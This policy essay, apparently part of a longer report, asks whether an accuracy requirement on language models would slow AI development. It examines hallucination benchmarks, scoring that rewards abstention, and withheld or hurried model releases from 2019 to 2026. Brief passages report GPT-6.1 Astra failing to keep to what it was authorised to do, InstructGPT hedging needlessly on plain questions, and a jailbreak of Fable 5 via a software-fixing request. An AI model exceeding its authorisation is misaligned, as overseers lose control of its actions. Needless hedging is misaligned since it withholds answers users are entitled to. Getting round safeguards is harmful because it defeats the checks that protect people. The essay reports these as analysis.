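Under the rules of the game, the size of the speed advantage would probably have made little difference. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 47 points at a speed of 1.05, 49 at 1.5 and 52 at 4. Almost all of these points come from the prize, which even the smallest lead wins, as in the original model. Careless play in this game is therefore compatible with nearly any speed advantage, even one close to 1, so it is not evidence for the factor of four.

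Moving faster also couldn't end the race sooner, because chance decided when it ended, whereas in Han and colleagues' model speed does bring the end closer. Two players who were always Unsafe would cover 13.5 steps in nine rounds and two who were always Safe would cover 9, but both pairs would divide the same prize at the same time. The players were competing for position, and nobody gained from the additional distance. This is why two Safe players do better than two Unsafe ones here once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, compared with 33% in the original model at the same speed.

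The experiment is thus more relevant to whether a company would follow an accuracy requirement on its own than to whether the requirement would slow the field. Players often responded to others' carelessness by being careless themselves, which suggests that companies could abandon a voluntary standard once one of them visibly ignored it. A rule that bound every company would, in principle, remove that pressure. The race experiment included no such rule, although Teesside University says the wider project is meant to study penalties, rewards and safety agreements. Such tests could show whether people keep to a common standard, but not how long a company would need to make a language model meet one, which depends on the standard and the technology.

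## What an accuracy requirement would have demanded of language models

Depending on the standard, an accuracy requirement could have delayed ChatGPT not at all or for longer than it has existed. Bova and colleagues' condition, that a model must stop confidently inventing information, can be read in at least three ways. A *zero-fabrication standard* would bar the release of any model that ever presents an invented fact with confidence. An *error-rate standard* would allow false answers to up to a set share of the questions on an agreed test. An *abstention standard* would allow a model to lack many facts, as long as it declines to answer whenever its chance of being right falls below a threshold.

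### Zero fabrication

A developer can easily meet the strictest accuracy standard if the model doesn't have to do much else. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can't write a letter or summarise an article.

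The difficulty is in combining perfect accuracy with the breadth of a language model. Kalai and colleagues' rough rule, that the error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in sorting valid statements from false ones, has two more terms in its full form:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text. If a model has no way of knowing a set of birthdays, it can only guess which dates are true, with an error rate of 0.5. Each person has two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the model's error rate when writing answers is at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 0.99 − δ. A low error rate therefore requires a large δ, which in practice means answering "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text. Pre-training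 pushes δ towards zero, so base models make these errors. Post-training can increase δ, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that all language models must hallucinate.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) presents a mild form of that view. A regulator could hardly distinguish a negligible error rate from zero by testing. If a model answers n questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short factual questions, so a perfect score would still leave room for an error rate of about 0.07%, or 700 false answers per million.

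No general-purpose chatbot had met a zero-fabrication standard by autumn 2026. A company with a product like ChatGPT ready in November 2022 would by then have waited about 46 months to release it. If the company had spent 24 months building the model, as in the schedules used earlier for the race model, a careless rival would have a speed advantage of (24 + 46)/24, or about 2.9. If the wait continued, that advantage would reach 4 in November 2028. The factor of four is therefore plausible for the arrival of a product under the strictest reading of the 2023 passage, though research could have continued privately during the wait.

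### What developers could achieve before ChatGPT

An error-rate standard needs a test, and researchers had written one by 2021. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

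The 58% score makes GPT-3 look better than it was, because Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful. A model that gave that answer every time would score 100%. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. But the test was also harsh, because the researchers chose 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently got right. When they changed a few words to turn the trick questions into ordinary trivia, the largest version of GPT-3 did well. The same model could therefore have passed or failed an error-rate standard in 2021, depending on how the questions were written.

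At the time, waiting for bigger models did not look like a solution. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a smaller version of GPT-3 answered that it would shatter, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were also less truthful in other model families. Their main explanation is that larger models more closely reproduce what people write, including their superstitions. They expected tuning models to be truthful to work better than making them larger.

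Tuning GPT-3 with human feedback made its answers more accurate. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using the kind of feedback that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's own. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3.

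This improvement took little computing power. Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Pre-training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Training it to imitate the sample answers took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together is less than 2% of the pre-training. If each further halving of the 41% took the same amount of compute, getting down to 1% would take five or six halvings and about a tenth of the pre-training compute. That estimate is probably too low, since the easiest errors tend to go first. It also leaves out the time people spend writing and ranking answers.

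A rule that permitted made-up information in up to a quarter of summaries would have allowed InstructGPT's release in early 2022 and probably would not have delayed ChatGPT. A 5% limit would have blocked InstructGPT.

Developers were also building models that could look things up. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web before answering, DeepMind's GopherCite supported its answers with quotations, and Google trained its LaMDA model to consult outside sources. Lin and colleagues later added results for several newer models, including WebGPT and InstructGPT, which did better than the original models but still scored far below humans. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't prevent every error. A model can still guess when its search finds nothing, and search doesn't help with counting. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, one leading model answered either 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts.

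### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Most tests do not reward a model for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some credit, but its marking scheme may still score a passable answer with invented details above "I don't know".

They propose a rule that would also supply the threshold for an abstention standard. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

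p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, while a model that is 60% sure should decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. A blind guess at a birthday now loses almost 3 points on average.

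Kalai and colleagues use two OpenAI models' results on the SimpleQA test to illustrate the problem. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, often declined to answer, while o4-mini almost never did. The last three rows of the table apply the scoring rule to these results.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, mistakes free | 22 | 24 |
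| Points if a mistake costs 1 (t = 50%) | −4 | −51 |
| Points if a mistake costs 3 (t = 75%) | −56 | −201 |

Under ordinary marking, o4-mini scores slightly higher even though it makes almost three times as many mistakes. Any substantial penalty for mistakes reverses the order. But gpt-5-thinking-mini also scores below zero in the last two rows, worse than a model that declined every question, because it was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, because neither was answering under this rule and SimpleQA's questions were designed to be hard for leading models.

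Models could detect some of their own doubtful answers well before GPT-5. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed InstructGPT to answer "I have no comment" if it was uncertain, it tended to decline when it might otherwise have stated a falsehood, and did so better than GPT-3. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied questions on which models often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

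If a developer had added such a check to a model that made 20 mistakes in every 100 answers, fewer than 3 mistakes would have got through at GPT-4's rate. The check would also have to leave true answers alone, and it might work less well on other kinds of question. Still, developers could probably have met a loose abstention standard in 2022 or 2023 after some months of extra work. This is a judgement, since no regulator set such a standard and nobody timed the work.

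In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the later models o1-preview and o1-mini, which spend longer reasoning before they answer, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that the extra reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't have the answer.

### How the models of 2026 would do

The most useful recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, scores models from −100 to 100 by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

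When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) appeared in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. By spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 33, according to Artificial Analysis. By autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis tests each model at several settings, and these are the best scores).

The share of questions that some of these models got wrong can be calculated from published scores. Artificial Analysis publishes the share that each model got right. For GPT-5 and Grok 4, *AA-Omniscience* also reports hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. GPT-5, for example, failed to get 61% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, so it got 49% of all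 the questions wrong. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the share wrong is the share right minus the overall score. GPT-5.5 got 57% right and scored 20, so it got 37% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Other (mostly declined) | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (late 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Grok 4 (late 2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
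| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy is harder to determine, because Artificial Analysis lists it neither among the three models with the highest accuracy nor among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Its absence from both lists and its score of 44 imply that it was wrong on between 6% and 21% of all questions, and right on between about 75% and 89% of those it answered.

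The next table sets these results against several versions of the three standards. "Hard questions" are those of AA-Omniscience.

| Standard | When leading models met it |
|---|---|
| No confident fabrication | Not by autumn 2026 |
| Inventions in under 25% of answers on tasks such as summarising | Early 2022 |
| Wrong on under 5% of hard questions | Not by autumn 2026 |
| Right on at least 50% of the hard questions they answer | By November 2025 |
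| Right on at least 75% of the hard questions they answer | About autumn 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1 just misses it, and GPT-6 Astra probably meets it) |
| Right on at least 90% of the hard questions they answer | Not by autumn 2026 |

The tests in the last three rows are easier to pass than a real abstention standard, because a model can get 75% of its answers right overall and still answer some questions it has almost no chance of getting right. But a model might decline more often if its instructions stated a threshold.

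MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, would do much better than the leaders on some of these measures. It has the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists, at 1%, so it gave wrong answers to at most 1% of the questions and would pass the 5% limit. A model of that size can hold relatively few facts, so it must have achieved this mainly by declining to answer. A company can therefore already meet an error-rate standard that accepts abstention with a model that few experts would want to consult.

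These tests probably overstate how often current products make errors. Expert-level questions are harder than most questions people ask. The tests also mainly measure what a model has stored from training. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, is designed for models without tools, whereas many chatbots now search the web. A regulator that tested whole products on everyday questions might find much lower error rates.

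The quality of the tests limits how strict a standard can be. *SimpleQA Verified* exists partly because some of the original SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. Lin and colleagues asked two outsiders to check TruthfulQA. One disagreed with 7% of a sample of the reference answers. The other answered a different sample of questions, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes. Even so, nobody could use such a test to enforce a 1% error limit without a better answer key.

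### Whether accuracy is separate from capability

If language models become accurate only as they become more capable in general, a company can't reach the same capability sooner by skipping the accuracy work. In that case, the race model's assumption that a company adds safety to its product at the expense of speed is wrong.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how much common safety tests measure general capability. The researchers gave each chat model a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and compared it with the model's results on safety tests. TruthfulQA scores correlated 81% with capability and 83% with the computing power used in training. For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of about 82% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

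Lin and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021, when the larger models did worse. Tuning for conversation can't be the whole explanation, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 70% even among base models. These correlations don't show that capability makes models truthful, because the more capable models also differed in their training data, and by 2024 developers had known about TruthfulQA for three years.

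How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy is much less closely tied to capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 20% between accuracy and one measure of calibration, the root-mean-square calibration error. (Another popular measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 96%, but it combines calibration with accuracy.) They also found that calibration errors were 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. OpenAI had seen something similar in GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were accurate before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

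More recent results show the same split. In late 2025, *AA-Omniscience* classed Claude 4.5 Haiku and Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B as less knowledgeable but more reliable, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as more knowledgeable but less reliable. When GPT-5.5 came out in spring 2026, it had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but its overall score was 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* attributes the lower score to GPT-5.5 giving more wrong answers and admitting less often that it didn't know.

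Much therefore depends on whether a rule counts "I don't know" as a failure. If it does, companies can pass only by building models that have learned more facts, which is largely ordinary capability research. If it doesn't, they can pass by improving abstention in their existing models. Bova and colleagues' word "confidently" suggests the second kind of rule, which would have delayed products much less.

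### What reliability costs in other performance

Tuning a model to behave better can make it worse at other things, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Their first tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Mixing some of the original pre-training into the tuning recovered most of the loss. The model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

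The contractors still preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. The tuning therefore gave OpenAI a more attractive product, but accuracy was only part of the reason. The researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and prioritized truthfulness only in the final evaluation. The study doesn't show how much performance the model would have lost on other tasks if they had tuned it mainly for accuracy.

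InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions that had plain answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the size of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters.

Abstention also leaves users with fewer answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right almost as often as o4-mini, but it declined to answer more than half the questions. Many users might prefer a guess they could check. If only one company made its models abstain more, it would also look worse on most leaderboards, whereas an industry-wide rule would put its rivals at the same disadvantage.

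These costs are modest compared with the cost of pre-training, and they give no reason to think a careful developer would have moved at a quarter of the speed. A much longer delay is plausible only if the standard had required models to answer hard questions correctly. Companies would then have needed larger and better models before they could sell any, and would have had to pay for them without the income and investment that came with release.

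## Releases that were held back, 2019 to 2026

Developers have several times finished a language model and then kept it from the public for months, seldom because of accuracy. OpenAI feared misuse in 2019, Anthropic feared a race between companies in 2022, and both feared cyberattacks in 2026. Google's worry about wrong answers was the closest to an accuracy requirement. But whatever the reason for a delay, a company that isn't selling its finished model is in much the same position, so these cases give some idea of what happens to research during a delay.

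### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. The model's text was worrying because it was convincing, so making it more accurate would not have removed the concern. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. It released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

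Outsiders reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it in stages. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research to study this "staged release" and two later attempts to control how researchers share their work. It describes a field whose members expect one another to publish code and models promptly, so a company that withholds a model goes against the field's habits. By June 2019 an undergraduate had trained his own version of GPT-2, though he decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published a full-sized copy trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google, giving the public a comparable model six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

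Research at OpenAI does not seem to have paused while GPT-2 was held back. In 2019, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The same team, then at OpenAI, went on to lead the training of GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, 15 months after GPT-2, which had come eight months after the first GPT. The longer gap may not be due to the hold, because GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and a jump of that size takes longer to prepare in any case.

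OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API and never published the weights. Training a copy would have cost far more than the free computing two graduates had used to replicate GPT-2, so it was harder for outsiders to end later holds early by releasing their own copies.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

In January 2020, Google described an experimental chatbot, Meena, but did not release it. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and let small groups of people try a restricted version from August 2022. The general public first got a LaMDA chatbot when Google opened Bard in March 2023, 22 months after LaMDA was announced.

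Google's reasons for caution were close to the condition that Bova and colleagues imagined. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had defended the company's caution at a staff meeting. He told employees that giving people wrong information would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, and that factual accuracy mattered especially in products that resemble a search engine. But Google had published no standard that LaMDA had to meet, and it opened Bard to the public after ChatGPT had succeeded, when Google's models still invented facts.

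Google kept building larger models while it held LaMDA back. In April 2022, when most people still couldn't use LaMDA, Google described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters to LaMDA's 137 billion. PaLM came 11 months after LaMDA, a shorter gap than the 16 months between Meena and LaMDA.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's chatbots, left the company in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google's reluctance to release their work had frustrated them. Departures like these can slow the company that delays a release without slowing the field, since the researchers continue their work elsewhere. If a rule had applied to every company, they could not have avoided the delay by leaving.

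### The first Claude

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. The company says it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for Time magazine, that it finished in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, so it held the model back for between six months and a year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that releasing Claude would start a race and leave too little time to make such systems safe, so the company instead used it for safety research and internal testing. After ChatGPT's release set off that race, Anthropic began to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

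In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in 2026, Amodei said of the decision to withhold Claude that "probably the world gained a few months". He also said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, and Perrigo puts the likely cost at billions of dollars. Amodei isn't a neutral judge, because the story reflects well on his company. By his account, "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were, so withholding Claude did not keep the idea from rivals.

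Delaying Claude had some value to Anthropic as a signal. A company's promise to be careful is more believable if the company loses something by keeping or breaking it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the delay as an "installment cost", which a company continues to bear after making its decision. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety read the delay as a sign of sincerity. A legal requirement to wait would remove that benefit, because waiting would no longer show that a company was sincere.

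Claude was Anthropic's first model, so there is no earlier pace of release to compare with what followed. Claude 2 came out in July 2023, four months after the first Claude, and Claude 3 in March 2024. According to Perrigo, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. So although Anthropic lost customers by waiting, the delay did not keep it from the front of the field for long. The company had raised more than $7 billion by mid-2024, but much of that money arrived after ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund language models. Anthropic therefore gained from the release of ChatGPT, which an industry-wide accuracy requirement might have prevented.

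### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 is the best-documented of these cases, and the only one in which the developer is known to have asked forecasters what effect a longer delay would have. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report that accompanied the model, dates the end of training to August 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months later, on 14 March 2023, though Microsoft had already been using an early version in its Bing search engine for about five weeks.

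In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and it eventually engaged more than 50. It then trained the model to refuse harmful requests and to invent less. On OpenAI's internal tests, the released model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented additions when working from a given text. These figures don't show how much the delay improved accuracy, because they don't compare the released model with GPT-4 as it stood in August. Part of the training against hallucination also used data from ChatGPT, which a strict accuracy requirement would have kept from being released.

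Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also used it to detect invented additions in answers and to grade the model's own replies against written rules during reinforcement learning. The company had its models rewrite forbidden requests into similar but harmless ones, to train GPT-4 to tell them apart. A ban on release would still let developers use a finished model as a research tool while building the next one.

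It is uncertain how much of the seven months was delay. OpenAI writes that it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, but people who discussed the document online soon after it appeared quoted the same sentence with "eight months" instead. OpenAI has since revised the text, which now mentions an image generator that came out later in 2023. In a footnote to the six-month figure, OpenAI adds that some safety work had begun even earlier, so the two figures may count from different starting points.

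Safety work also doesn't have to delay a release. *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, a post on an internet forum, suggests that OpenAI may have needed the time anyway to turn a base model into a useful product, and tested its safety in parallel. This is plausible, because OpenAI counts "iteration" in its six months, and by the end people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of two GPT-3.5 models 70% and 61% of the time. Even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted much of that improvement.

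Even if all seven months were a precaution, they imply a small speed advantage. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020 and finished training GPT-4 26 months later. The hold stretched those 26 months to 33, so

s = 33/26 ≈ 1.27.

If half of the seven months was ordinary product work, a careless developer would have needed 29.5 months, and the slowdown factor s falls to about 1.12. If s had been four, the 26 months would have become 104, and GPT-4 would have come out in early 2029.

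The next generation did not come late either. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, compared with 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The comparison is rough because version numbers are partly a matter of marketing. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, a forecaster's review of his own predictions, offers a little more evidence, since GPT-4 came out sooner than he had expected even with the hold.

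### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI chose its forecasters for their record in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to GPT-4's timing, publicity and method of sale would affect what it calls "acceleration risk". They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce this risk, and that a quieter launch would too. (OpenAI adds that it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet helps less when people can easily try a new ability for themselves.)

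OpenAI's forecasting exercise is the closest these cases come to a direct test of whether release speeds up the field, but OpenAI published very little of it. The system card omits the size of the predicted effect, the number of forecasters, the exact questions and the range of the answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forecasters expected six more months of waiting to slow other developers by a week or by a year.

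OpenAI's term covers a decline in safety standards, the spread of bad norms and the earlier arrival of advanced AI, so the forecast may not have been about speed. Forecasters could have expected a longer hold to protect safety standards without slowing research. OpenAI describes its method as experimental and does not explain why it launched without waiting longer after receiving the forecast.

### Security holds in 2026

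The holds of 2026 were mostly shorter, and the main worry was that people would use the models to break into computer systems. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. Anthropic gave a group of technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models.

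Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails. It passes dangerous questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The underlying model could still do harm, but the guardrails let Anthropic sell most of its abilities while blocking the rest. An abstention standard for accuracy would similarly let a developer release a model that declined questions it couldn't answer reliably.

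The hold on Mythos Preview did not stop Anthropic from improving it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, are updates of the April model. By August Anthropic had two models that the public could not use, one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and intended only for internal use, according to a company document summarised in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders who judged Anthropic's progress by its products would have underestimated it.

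According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

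The reason was a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the source of the report. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

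Anthropic's main objection was that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying that standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection applies equally to a strict accuracy requirement, because a ban on all invented facts would have halted deployments in 2022. The suspension ended even though the model was still not perfectly resistant. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The 18 days show how quickly one company could fix one narrow fault to the satisfaction of one government, with no published standard to meet, but they give little idea of how long it would take to fix a broad fault like hallucination.

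The suspension had little visible effect on Anthropic's next model. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5. But later releases may take longer because Anthropic also promised to let the government test its most advanced models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and that the company had paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days later, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The hold may have delayed the release by more or less than 27 days, depending on when OpenAI would otherwise have launched it.

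Unlike a ban on release, a pause in internal work stops researchers from using the model at all. Dangerous hacking ability can justify a pause, because the model might attack other computers from inside the company. An accuracy requirement gives no comparable reason for one, because a model that gets birthdays wrong does little harm on its developer's own machines.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so early that month the length of the delay was not yet known.

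GPT-6.1 was planned for only one or two months after GPT-6, whereas the hold on GPT-4 alone had lasted seven months. A fixed period of checking matters more when development cycles are shorter. If checks take two months, a developer that skips them has a speed advantage of 1.08 when building takes 24 months, but 1.5 when it takes four. Developers can avoid most of this delay by running the checks while they build, unless the checks restrict internal use.

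### When one company waits and others don't

A common objection to holding a model back is that a rival will release something similar, so that the careful company loses its lead and the public gains no time. The objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a company holds a finished model for *h* months, and another developer will publish a comparable one after *m* months. The public gets whichever comes first, so

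public's wait = the smaller of *h* and *m*.

A company that holds back a model on its own can delay public access by no more than its lead over the next developer. If a rule makes every developer hold a finished model for *h* months, rivals can't release theirs sooner, so the public waits the full *h* months.

The table applies this to the four earlier cases. The choice of comparable models is a judgement, and Claude has a range because two accounts give different dates for when Anthropic finished it.

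| Model | Holder waited | Comparable model from someone else | Public's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 months | After 6 months (the Brown graduates' copy) | 6 months |
| LaMDA | 22 months | After 18 months (ChatGPT) | 18 months |
| Claude | 6 to 12 months | After 3 to 9 months (ChatGPT) | 3 to 9 months |
| GPT-4 | 7 months | None before its release | 7 months |

The objection fits the first three cases. In each, someone else served the public while the holder waited, and Google and Anthropic both lost ground in consumer products. Still, waiting gained some time, and Amodei's "few months" matches the low end of the range for Claude. GPT-4 is the exception, because OpenAI was far enough ahead to wait seven months without losing its place. A clear leader loses much less by waiting than a company in a close race does.

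Amodei compares his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry's incentives so that no company faced that choice. In the same article, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that companies could easily abandon voluntary commitments for profit, and said that governments should set the thresholds.

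Anthropic's later conduct is evidence for both sides. In February 2026 it loosened its safety commitments, and TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) reports that it cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. A company would do this if it no longer expected others to wait with it. But within two months it withheld Mythos Preview, although no law required it to. Perhaps companies can more easily hold back a release despite competition when the possible harm is sudden and people could trace it to one company. The harm from false answers is more diffuse, and Google, the only company that held back a release largely because of them, stopped waiting after a rival released its own model.

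An accuracy requirement for every company would address the complaint that holding a model back means losing the lead, but it would also make the holds longer. ChatGPT's success helped end the holds on LaMDA and Claude. Under a common requirement, a company could release a model only after it met the standard, even if a competitor had already released one.

Whether research would then have slowed is harder to say. In most of these cases the developers kept training models during the delay, which is good evidence that delaying a release doesn't by itself stop development. But each developer either had other products to sell or worked in an industry where someone else was selling language models and attracting investors. None of these cases shows how a company would pay for its next model if nobody in the industry could release one.

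A rule for every company would usually have covered only the companies in one country. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Two leading American developers were then under restriction at once, but their Chinese competitors were not. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions critics who argued that the shutdown gave those competitors time to catch up. As with a single company that holds back a model, a national rule can keep a kind of model from the rest of the world only until foreign developers build and release their own.

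## Releases that were hurried, and the time lost afterwards

The time a company saves by skipping a safety step is reduced by the time it later spends dealing with the consequences. If it has to withdraw the product or stop training, it saves less time and could in principle lose time overall. This is hard to measure because companies often announce a withdrawal or a pause but seldom say how long the skipped checks would have taken.

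### False answers in public

Three large companies had trouble with false answers from their chatbots within three months, around the time of ChatGPT's launch. The first was Meta, Facebook's parent company. On 15 November 2022, it opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model it had trained on 48 million scientific articles. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said people could type in some text and get a paper with relevant references and formulas. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) described the model's output as "alarmingly plausible nonsense" in the title of an article about it.

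Meta's team paused the Galactica demo on 17 November and offered the models to researchers who asked for them, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). No law required the withdrawal, which *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* links to controversy over the model's potential to generate false or misleading articles.

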